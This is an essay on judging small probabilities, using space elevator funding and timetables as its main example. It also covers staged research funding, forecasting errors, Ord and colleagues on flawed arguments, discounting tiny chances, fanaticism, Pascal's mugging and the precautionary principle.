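A trillion dollars is a round figure for the payoff. Advocates expect an early elevator to lift about 30,000 tonnes a year. If it saved 1,000 dollars on every kilogram, it would save 30 billion dollars a year and take 33 years to save a trillion. Scientific American reported a workshop's estimate that an elevator could lift a kilogram to geostationary orbit for about 1.50 dollars, compared with 22,000 on the space shuttle. Rockets have become much cheaper since the shuttle retired, so an elevator would now save less. If the payoff were 100 billion dollars, a 10-billion-dollar elevator would need a 10% chance of success to break even.

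A late payoff is also worth less. At 4% interest, $1 trillion received in 30 years is worth about $308 billion today, which raises the break-even chance from 1% to about 3.2%.

"Not impossible" can feel like a stronger argument than it is. *Futuristic Physicists?*, a post by a physics professor on the blog Do the Math, begins with an undergraduate who announced, "If it can be imagined, it can be done", while the other students nodded. Yudkowsky suggests in his essay on Read the Sequences that people feel obliged to give up a belief if its probability is zero, but entitled to keep it if the probability is only tiny. Someone who thinks this way can feel they have won an argument about a space elevator once an engineer admits that the chance isn't zero.

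### Paying for a test first

Advocates can reasonably reply to the break-even calculation that nobody has to spend the whole 10 billion dollars at once. Suppose the project has a 0.1% chance of success, so that building it now would lose 9 billion dollars on average, and a laboratory offers to test a new cable material. The test has a 1% chance of success, and success would raise the project's chance to 10%. Failure would reduce the project's chance to practically zero, because 1% of 10% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

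If the test succeeds, the project is worth 10% of a trillion dollars minus the 10 billion cost, or 90 billion dollars. If it fails, the sponsor abandons the project. The test therefore has a 1% chance of yielding a project worth 90 billion dollars, so a sponsor should be willing to pay up to 900 million dollars for it, even though the full project isn't worth starting.

Staged funding makes research worthwhile at lower probabilities, but planners still have to estimate the probability. If the project's chance of success were one in a million, and passing the test would still raise it to 10%, the test would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and would be worth at most 900,000 dollars. Spending 50 million dollars on it would be a waste, although the same test would be an excellent purchase if the project's chance were one in a thousand.

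The calculation also assumes that sponsors will stop after a failure. If they would carry on regardless, the test is worth nothing to them because it can't change what they do.

Staging also affects the order of the work. Suppose a test of the cable material costs 50 million dollars and has a 1% chance of success, and a prototype climber costs the same and has an 80% chance. Testing the material first costs 50.5 million dollars on average, because the sponsor would rarely need to build the climber. Building the climber first costs 90 million on average. When the costs are similar, planners should start with the step most likely to fail.

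Someone who calls every obstacle "difficult but not impossible" can't put them in this order. In ISEC's *October 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Robinson compares two climber designs and finds that their payloads differ by 77 kg, or 0.77%, while Nixon gives the strength of the preferred cable material as anywhere from 57 to 110 GPa. Working on climbers despite that uncertainty can be reasonable, since the work is cheap and the climbers' weight affects how strong the cable has to be. But funding climber and cable work at the same rate would be a mistake.

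### Two decades of timetables

Edwards finished his study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts in January 2003. The Space Review's *The space elevator*, published that year, describes a plan to launch a thin ribbon by rocket and have more than 200 climbers thicken it over about two years. Edwards estimated the technical cost at $7 billion and the total at about $10 billion, and said an elevator could be running in 15 years.

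Edwards and his co-author also examined nine kinds of hazard, including lightning, wind, space debris and radiation. According to The Space Review, none looked likely to stop the project. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if engineers had a 95% chance of overcoming each of nine independent hazards, they would have only a 63% chance of overcoming all nine. The list also left out the largest problem, the strength of the material, which Edwards called "the hurdle". Fibres containing nanotubes were then only about as strong as steel.

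His former business partner, Michael Laine, founded LiftPort to build an elevator commercially, and its website counted down to an opening on 12 April 2018. In April 2007 Laine lost the company's office building, his main asset, to foreclosure, as The Space Review later reported. By 2016, when Cosmic Log published *Space elevator fans keep looking up*, the countdown was on indefinite hold and NASA had stopped funding the technology. Laine kept going, and Scientific American's *Space Elevator Enthusiasts Push On despite Lengthy Time Frames and Long Odds* describes how he raised over 62,000 dollars from the public for robot climbers, as an early step towards an elevator on the Moon.

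In 2012, Obayashi announced its plan to begin construction in 2025 and operations by 2050. The company's *Jerome Pearson Memorial Lecture* (2025), given that September, lists research on cable materials, cable movement, climbers, energy supply and atmospheric electricity, including tests of materials in space, but no construction. Yoji Ishikawa, who works on future technology at Obayashi, told Business Insider that the company was working on research, rough design, partnership building and promotion.

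According to The American Bazaar's *The Space Elevator remains a fantasy* (2022), China also announced a target date of 2045 in 2018, and Google's research laboratory had dropped its own design in 2014 because nobody could make a perfect nanotube strand longer than a metre.

| Year of statement | Who | Timetable | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Edwards | 15 years | 2018 |
| 2003 | LiftPort | Countdown | 12 April 2018 |
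| 2004 | Edwards | 15 years | 2019 |
| 2012 | Edwards | 10 to 15 years "technologically", much longer "realistically" | after 2022–2027 |
| 2012 | Obayashi | Construction from 2025 | 2050 |
| 2018 | China | Target date | 2045 |
| 2026 | Bentley | "just a few years" | about 2030 |
| 2026 | ISEC | 10 to 20 years once the technology and money exist | none |

The expected wait for a space elevator was 15 years in 2003 and is 10 to 20 years now, but many of these timetables may not be forecasts. Edwards told Seattle Met (2012) that an elevator was technologically possible in 10 or 15 years, but that "realistically it's going to take much longer". His 15 years seems to have been the time the work would need if the money and the material were available. Such a schedule can be sound even when the chance of ever starting is one in a million, so readers who take it for a forecast confuse how long the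 work would take with how likely it is to happen.

Even schedules for ordinary large projects are unreliable. At a congress in October 2026, Ishikawa, who chairs an international committee's work on milestones and schedules for the elevator, said that only 0.1% of megaprojects finish on time and within budget. If that figure applied to Obayashi's plan, its chance of doing so would be about one in a thousand, even if a suitable cable already existed.

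Experts have also been too confident about technologies in general. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The panel rated the use of computers throughout business among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

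Kahn and Wiener's wording also allows a milder reading, in which they gave most items a 65% to 90% chance. Muehlhauser thinks this less plausible, because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83%. They were overconfident on either reading, but by a factor of about two at most. We can learn little from this record about forecasters who give a technology a one-in-a-thousand chance, whose errors could be far larger.

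### The graphene breakthrough of 2026

In the late summer of 2026, news outlets around the world reported that scientists had made a breakthrough on the cable. The Emirati daily Al Bayan ran the headline *وداعاً للصواريخ.. اختراق علمي يقرب حلم أول «مصعد فضائي»* ("Farewell to rockets: a scientific breakthrough brings the dream of the first space elevator closer") (البيان, 2026). In Taiwan, 黃嬿 (2026) reported in *《2001：太空漫遊》作者預言成真？* ("Has the prophecy of the author of *2001: A Space Odyssey* come true?") that a South Korean team could make polycrystalline graphene in sheets about 1,000 metres long and half a metre wide, at about two metres a minute, and that ISEC proposed stacking some 20,000 layers of it.

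The length and speed weren't new. ISEC slides from 2022 already list a South Korean company, Charmgraphene, as making graphene sheet at two metres a minute in lengths of up to a kilometre, though on foil only 30 cm wide. The press covered it that year too, with an Inverse article suggesting that the problem of the cable "may finally be resolved". The main change by 2026 was in the advocates' choice of material. In 2022 they treated polycrystalline sheet as a step towards stronger single-crystal graphene, but by 2026 they thought it might be good enough itself.

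A kilometre of sheet is also only a hundred-thousandth of a cable 100,000 km long. At two metres a minute, one production line would need about 95 years to make a single layer, and finishing 20,000 layers in ten years would take 190,000 such lines. Bentley's article in BBC Science Focus describes the cable as "thousands of metres" long, but it would have to be at least 36 million metres long to reach geostationary height. A reader relying on the article would underestimate the length by a factor of about 10,000.

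The strength of graphene was not settled either. While preparing for ISEC's September conference, Nixon gave polycrystalline graphene a strength of 90 to 99 GPa, based on the 2013 experiment by Lee and colleagues. His colleague John Knapman challenged this with a 2024 paper in which the sceptic Pugno and his co-authors put the likely strength between 57 and 110 GPa and recommended quoting the lower figure. Nixon then searched the literature, found results from 35 to 110 GPa, and now quotes 57 to 110. At 90 GPa, graphene's strength for its weight would be about 40 million joules per kilogram, well above the 30 million that Robinson thinks a cable may need. At 57 GPa it would be about 25 million, too little even before any safety margin.

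Nixon's correction appeared within weeks of the headlines and shows the advocates checking their own claims. The news reports were also partly accurate. 黃嬿 writes that riding an elevator to space is still very far off, and that building one would take 10 to 20 years even with the technology and money in place. But "closer" is true whether a chance has risen from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 5%. Bentley's "just a few years" is harder to defend, since Metaculus forecasters gave only a 3% chance to either an elevator or a skyhook by 2046. The report he calls recent is from the International Academy of Astronautics, whose two major studies of the subject date from 2013 and 2019.

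ISEC's president answered doubters with the story of Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked Goddard's claim that rockets could work in space, and it printed a correction in 1969 as Apollo 11 flew to the Moon. The story shows that a ridiculed idea can succeed. To estimate how likely such ideas are to succeed, we would also have to count the ones that failed, and nobody remembers most of them.

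### When a modest chance counts as none

The opposite mistake is to treat a modest chance as if it were zero. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard worried that uranium might sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which would make an atomic bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, a leading expert, called this a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Fermi ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

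The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both cited this episode as evidence that experts can be badly wrong about a technology only a few years before it arrives. Ord quotes the words "remote possibility" in his main text and gives Fermi's 10% estimate in a footnote. A critic objected that the estimate makes the episode weaker evidence of error. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the evidence well and been unlucky.

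Fermi's successful chain reaction in 1942 would be very strong evidence against a forecaster who had put its chance at one in a million, but it is only mild evidence against one who had said 10%. The second forecaster gave the chain reaction a probability 100,000 times as high.

A defender of Ord and Yudkowsky answered that a forecast is of little use if it misleads everyone who hears it. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%, so an official who heard only those words would have made the same mistake as one who heard a bad forecast. The defender also argued that Fermi's exact figure does not matter, because in 1939 he lacked most of the information he needed, as people forecasting new technology usually do.

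The first answer is right about the danger of the words, but that problem is easy to fix by asking for a number, as Rabi did. The second is right that Fermi was uncertain, but uncertainty is a reason to say 10%, as he did, instead of one in a million.

A few famous cases cannot show how often experts are wrong either, because people remember these forecasts for having failed. Ord and Yudkowsky also cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy in 1933, and Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 is said to have put powered flight 50 years away. Such cases still set a rough minimum. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2% of such inventions surprised some of the people best placed to foresee them, which is much more than one in a thousand.

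Even surveys of experts can hide the difference between a small chance and none. The professor behind Do the Math asked physicists when humans were likely to achieve 20 futuristic feats, such as teleportation and a colony on Mars. The most pessimistic answer available was "< 1% likely to ever happen, or impossible". A physicist who gave a feat a one in 200 chance had to choose the same answer as one who thought it violated the laws of nature. For the project with a trillion-dollar payoff, a one in 200 chance is worth 5 billion dollars.

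### A claim that laboratories could check

In the summer of 2023, a South Korean group announced that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and every known one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure. People used prediction markets to bet on whether other laboratories would confirm this unlikely claim, with play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket.

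Prices rose to tens of percent in early August, as videos of partly floating samples spread online. They fell to a few percent within weeks, after laboratories failed to find superconductivity and traced a sudden drop in the material's resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide.

A single failed claim can't show that 30% was too high or that hope overwhelmed traders' judgement. The rapid fall in price shows that traders responded to evidence. Once the price had fallen to a few percent, it was a poor guide to whether traders thought the remaining chance was one in a thousand or one in a million, because distortions keep market prices well above tiny probabilities.

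The laboratories' response was also a good example of staged funding. LK-99 can be made from common ingredients with a few days in a furnace, so checking the claim was worthwhile even for a researcher who thought it very unlikely to be true. There is no similarly quick, inexpensive test for a space elevator cable, because a small strong sample does not show whether anyone can make a long one. This has let advocates and sceptics disagree for more than twenty years.

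### Confusion, salesmanship or optimism?

There seems to be no direct evidence that magnitude insensitivity drives space elevator funding or schedules. Experiments on insurance and risk make such an effect plausible, since people often offered the same amount for chances that differed a hundredfold or more. But those experiments studied individuals protecting themselves against losses, rather than committees or companies investing in a technology.

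The amounts that funders committed don't look like the result of confusion. By 2004 NASA had given more than 500,000 dollars to study Edwards's idea, and Congress had earmarked another 2.5 million. In the trillion-dollar example, success is worth 990 billion dollars after the cost of building, so spending 3 million makes sense if it raises the chance of success by about three in a million. Approving the money would have been reasonable for someone who put the overall chance at one in a thousand but not for someone who put it at one in a million, and nobody seems to have recorded what the funders believed. Obayashi hasn't let its elevator crowd out its other work either. A manager told IIT Magazine that 70% to 80% of the company's technology budget goes to current issues, and the elevator shares the rest with every other long-term idea.

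Salesmanship could also explain the dates. A countdown helps a company raise money whether or not its founder believes in it. The Register (2007) reported that state regulators accused LiftPort of raising at least $117,000 from at least 85 investors by selling unregistered securities. Ishikawa's list of Obayashi's activities includes promotion, and a construction company gains publicity from an elevator plan even if it never builds one. But Laine had put his own building at risk to fund LiftPort and said it would be unethical to ask his investors for more money, which looks more like optimism than a sales trick.

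An optimist and a person with magnitude insensitivity can make identical public statements, but the optimist overestimates the probability, while the other person fails to use it. Edwards may have done neither. He knew that his timetable depended on money and material. When he decided that the elevator would take much longer, he asked himself whether he wanted to spend his life on it, and he changed jobs.

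In a Virginia Tech thesis that draws on interviews with Edwards and Laine, Derek Pearson argues that the elevator failed in practice because American engineers and NASA were committed to rockets. If so, funders gave the idea too little support rather than too much. The other explanations could also be true, since an institution can neglect a technology that its advocates oversell. But a commitment to rockets can't explain why nanotube fibres were too weak, and researchers had many reasons besides space travel to make them stronger.

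An experiment could separate the explanations better than the history can. Researchers could give grant reviewers the same proposal for a space elevator material, along with an independent panel's estimate of its chance of success, set at random to one in a thousand or one in a million. They would then ask each reviewer for a budget and their own estimate of the chance. If reviewers in both groups repeated the panel's figure but awarded the same budget, they would be showing magnitude insensitivity. Optimists would give a higher estimate than the panel's. To detect salesmanship, the researchers would have to ask the project's advocates, offering some of them privacy and a reward for accuracy. If advocates gave much lower chances in private than in public, the dates were probably part of their sales pitch.

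## When treating small probabilities alike may be reasonable

A grant reviewer may be reasonable to give a space elevator the same budget whether its chance of success is estimated at one in a thousand or one in a million. The reviewer can accept that a panel of experts calculated the one-in-a-million figure honestly and still doubt that anyone can reason about an unbuilt machine reliably enough to support it.

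### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into arithmetic. They start with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's writers can give only the chance that applies if their own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the chance that matters to a reader is:

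P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so the first half hardly matters. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, so this reader should treat the two reports alike.

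Ord and his co-authors thought one in a thousand was a generous estimate of how rarely arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and hospital studies that imply a wrong dose in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Neither figure measures how often a careful risk assessment reaches the wrong conclusion, since many mistakes don't change the result.

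Their most relevant case is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Physicists had calculated that its chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%. It did contain a flaw, because it relied on the survival of planets and stars through natural collisions. Observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, which weakens that evidence. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

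Some estimates are far lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a larger machine near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Such a number can only be the chance if the physicists' assumptions are true, because nobody can be that sure of the assumptions.

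Critics object that a flaw in an estimate could just as easily mean the true chance is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is tiny, almost any other value is higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who suspects a bug in the model should move back towards what they would have believed without the model, which might be 50%.

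This also explains why a lottery ticket's odds have no such floor. Someone who misunderstands how a draw with a billion players works still has no reason to think it favours any particular player, so one in a billion remains the best estimate. The size of the floor depends on what a person would believe if the argument failed. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so doubts about our physics give us no reason to avoid dropping it.

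Several independent arguments can justify a lower probability than one argument can. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Real arguments are rarely that independent, because the same people often make them using the same theories.

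A floor of one in a million wouldn't justify the reviewer, because one in a thousand is still far above it. But the floor under a forecast about technology can be much higher. Suppose a sceptic calculates from known materials that a space elevator has a one-in-a-million chance of existing by 2100. A reader might think there is a 10% chance that the sceptic has overlooked something, such as a new kind of fibre, and that in that case the elevator would have a 2% chance. The reader's overall estimate would then be about 1 in 500, or about 1 in 345 if the sceptic had said one in a thousand. The reader has good reason to treat the two forecasts nearly alike, but not to treat either as zero.

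The floor is lower for an elevator within five years, because engineers would hardly have time to lay the cable even if the sceptic were wrong about the material. If the sceptic has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of an elevator in that case is 1 in 10,000, the floor is one in a million.

### Can anyone be 99.99% sure?

The right height for the floor depends partly on how reliable people can be at best. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who is 99.99% sure of a statement is claiming they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He doubts that anyone could do this for statements like "53 is a prime number".

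He pointed to an anecdote that de Blanc (2008) published in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*. One person agreed to pay someone 100 dollars if 7 was not prime, then accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and a series of larger numbers. The bettor correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepted the bet on 51, which is 3 × 17, and lost.

Chris Hallquist disagreed in *You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime*. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so you only need to check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. In Hallquist's view, the man lost his bet because he grew careless, which doesn't show that he should have doubted that 7 is prime. Being unable to produce 9,999 more equally certain statements doesn't make the first one less certain.

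Hallquist also quotes Yudkowsky admitting an inconsistency. Yudkowsky didn't think he could make a million statements as safe as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Yet he would have been much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world.

Hallquist is right about 53, because anyone can check that it is prime in a few seconds by dividing it by four small numbers. Yudkowsky is right that people use extreme figures too freely, as the quizzes on extreme odds showed. A forecast about technology in 2100 is more like the quiz questions than the arithmetic, because nobody can check the reasoning with a quick calculation. An engineer who gives a space elevator a one-in-a-million chance by 2100 is probably claiming more certainty than anyone can have about it.

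Doubting extreme figures doesn't mean replacing them all with the same moderate one. Hallquist warns against using 0.1% to mean "practically impossible". Someone who took a 0.1% risk of death every day would live less than three years on average, so someone who wrongly thought leaving the house carried this risk might never go out.

### Chances too small to count

Others defend ignoring small chances. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that a sensible person should disregard any chance below one in ten thousand. He chose this limit because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which such men don't worry about. The mathematician Émile Borel later put the limit for everyday life at one in a million.

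The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that always maximizing expected utility can leave people poor and near death for the sake of very unlikely prizes, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, he named the rule after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about a coin game.

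In this puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), and there are infinitely many results. By expected value the game is therefore worth any price, though few people would pay even 100 dollars to play. If the player ignores every result less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 count and the game is worth 19 dollars. Under Buffon's limit it is worth 13 dollars.

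But a limit doesn't justify treating one in a thousand and one in a million alike, because someone who follows Buffon gives full weight to the first and none to the second. The rule treats chances as equal only when they are all below the limit, and Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, counts this as a fault. People who follow such a rule are indifferent between a risk below the limit and a much smaller one, and they refuse any bet on an event below it, however good the terms.

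A more practical objection is that anyone can split a large risk into pieces that are each below the limit. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of a regulator who approves farm chemicals one at a time. If the limit is one in a million and each chemical has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, every one passes. After 2,000 approvals, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 560.

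Small risks also add up when many people each face one. An American's yearly chance of dying in a fire is well below Buffon's limit, but fires killed thousands of people in the United States in 2023. If everyone ignored the risk because it was below the limit, nobody would buy a smoke alarm.

Defenders can reply that people should apply the limit to the whole risk, not to each piece. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this view of seat belts, treating them as a way to reduce an overall risk. Hallquist estimates that a 100-mile drive has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of killing you. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years makes the equivalent of 6,000 such trips, for a total risk of about 0.6%.

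It isn't always clear what the whole is, though. Stefánsson points out that the regulator would have to judge every chemical anyone might ever submit, all at once, which no regulator can do. A workable alternative is to set the limit for each piece low enough to allow for the number of pieces. According to *Events of Low Probability*, aviation guidelines require fatal failures to have a probability of about one in a billion or less, which the essay interprets as no more than one death per billion hours of operation. Engineers have to calculate risks that small to meet the limit, so they can't treat them all as zero.

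Research on a long-shot technology is also divided into many projects. Suppose each laboratory project on cable materials has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing what a space elevator needs. A funder who followed Buffon would support none of them, but 5,000 independent projects would together have about a 5% chance of at least one success. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that one more dollar always changes a large project's chance of success by a tiny amount, so donors should ask whether the project as a whole has a reasonable chance.

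### When the prize is enormous

Some philosophers argue that for any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to make it better than a certain but modest good. This view is called fanaticism. It rests on the premises that a gamble is worth its probability multiplied by the value of the prize, and that there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

*Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. That is 1,000 years on average, so someone with 50 years left should drink it if they count only expected years.

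In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which contains 100 dollars, and promises to return tomorrow with something far more valuable. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that he is honest, a promise worth more than 100 million dollars makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expected value. If you lower your estimate to one in a billion, he can promise a thousand times more. Your estimate hardly matters, because he can always raise the prize to match it.

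One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability falls faster than the prize grows, the mugger can't persuade you by promising more. But it is hard to show that the probability always falls fast enough. Monton's rule is simpler, because you treat the chance that the mugger will deliver as zero and keep your wallet.

Refusing such gambles also has a drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed. Suppose you are certain to get one more healthy year. Someone offers to swap it for a 99% chance of a thousand years, and then that for a 98% chance of a million years. Each further swap makes the prize a thousand times larger and the chance 1% smaller than it was. Every swap looks attractive, but after 1,375 of them you have only a one-in-a-million chance of getting the prize. To avoid ending up with that gamble, you have to refuse one of the attractive swaps along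 the way.

To avoid this, you have to either refuse one of the swaps or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Refusing a swap means passing up an enormous improvement to avoid a slight increase in risk. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, gives everyday examples of both extremes. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark because you might win the lottery.

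Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One is that a tiny difference in probability can completely change how someone ranks two gambles. With a sharp cutoff, for example, a chance just above it counts in full and one just below it counts for nothing. Another is that the right choice today could depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If total value counts only up to a ceiling, for instance, one would need to know how close past events have already brought the total to that ceiling.

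On the other side, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics should spend all their efforts on tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people can reasonably leave some of these choices unranked, and so be neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. Each of these positions has an uncomfortable consequence, and the arguments don't settle which is the least bad.

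*Summary*, Harris's account of Wilkinson's paper, compares a charity that gives out mosquito nets with one that wants to simulate brains in computers and admits that its project is "probably physically impossible". A space elevator isn't in that category, and its usual payoff is finite, so people can put a value on a small chance of building one without being fanatics.

Fanaticism becomes relevant if an advocate says that the elevator would let trillions of people settle the solar system. Then one in a thousand and one in a million could both seem to justify almost any expense. But advocates of other long shots can promise just as much. Yudkowsky makes this point about efforts to protect humanity's future, where he expects that anyone who finds a tiny chance of a huge effect can also find a larger chance of an equal one. When the promised payoffs are all enormous, the choice between projects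 depends on their probabilities, so a thousandfold difference still matters just as much.

### Playing safe with imprecise forecasts

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. Morris reports that some of its advocates use it to argue for treating small probabilities alike:

1. A forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million.
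2. We don't know whether forecasters can tell such a chance from 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
3. When the harm would be catastrophic, underestimating the chance is much worse than overestimating it.
4. We should therefore act as if the chance were 0.001%.

The conclusion goes too far. Suppose that one in ten forecasts of 0.000001% should have been 0.001% and the other nine are correct. The average chance is then about 0.0001%, or one in a million, which is a hundred times the stated figure but only a tenth of the precautionary one. The third premise doesn't justify using the precautionary figure, because the expected loss already takes the size of the harm into account. Someone who also wants to be cautious can add a safety margin, but its size should depend on how often forecasters make this mistake, not on how far apart the two figures are.

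If Stan Pinsent is right that people overstate tiny chances much more often than they understate them, many small forecasts are already too high, and raising them further would make them worse. He accepted that a few people might give figures that are much too low, but pointed out that this would barely affect a median, which is what the 2022 tournament reported. His argument is weaker when a whole group understates the chance, as the quiz participants did, because the median is then too low as well.

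Stefánsson found a deeper problem with precautionary rules that overlook small differences in risk. Suppose a regulator ignores differences in risk smaller than one in a million. The chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in a million for policy A, 1.6 in a million for policy B and 2.2 in a million for policy C, and each policy brings greater benefits than the one before. The regulator prefers B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.6 in a million to the risk. But C's risk is 1.2 in a million higher than A's, which does count, so the regulator also prefers A to C. These preferences are circular, so none of the three policies is best.

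He proved that any rule of this kind violates transitivity if it also accepts some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. Defenders of the principle can avoid this result by refusing all such trade-offs, but few want to. Some would rather limit the principle to cases where nobody can judge even which of two outcomes is more likely, which his proof doesn't cover.

The precautionary argument is harder to apply to possible benefits, because supporters of any unlikely project could use it. A supporter of space elevators could argue that if forecasters can't tell a one-in-a-million chance of success from one in a thousand, and missing out on cheap space travel would be a great loss, governments should fund the elevator as if the chance were one in a thousand. But if governments did the same for 1,000 proposals that each had a one-in-a-million chance, they would expect about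 one success when the chance of any success was only about 0.1%.

### Saving effort

The most ordinary reason to treat small chances alike is that telling them apart takes time people could spend on other things. Ord and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method. They think an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not. If the house is worth 300,000 dollars, the extra risk costs its owner 30 cents on average, less than the value of the time it would take to read about it. For a builder who has sold a million such houses with the same fault, the expected loss totals 300,000 dollars, which may well justify an investigation.

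Attention is limited even when the stakes are high. Yudkowsky advises against panicking over every 0.01% chance of something big, because a person will probably meet dozens of them and have no time left for a likely danger. He also thinks anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail.

But people can't know that a chance isn't worth estimating until they have estimated it. Calling a chance "too small to consider" can also be an excuse. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's objection to calling ten per cent "remote", he would have named a smaller figure to end the conversation.

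A rough upper limit avoids much of this difficulty. A person can multiply the highest plausible chance by what they have at stake, and ignore the matter if the result is worth less than the time and effort of thinking about it. With 1,000 dollars at stake and a chance somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, the average loss is at most a dollar, so there is no need to find out where in that range the true chance lies.

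By this test, someone reading a news story about a space elevator can reasonably stop at "very unlikely", because nothing they do depends on the answer. A funder with 50 million dollars to spend on testing a cable material needs a more precise estimate, because in the earlier example the test was worth buying at only one of the two probabilities. A 100,000-dollar study would be cheap if it could show which probability was closer to the truth.
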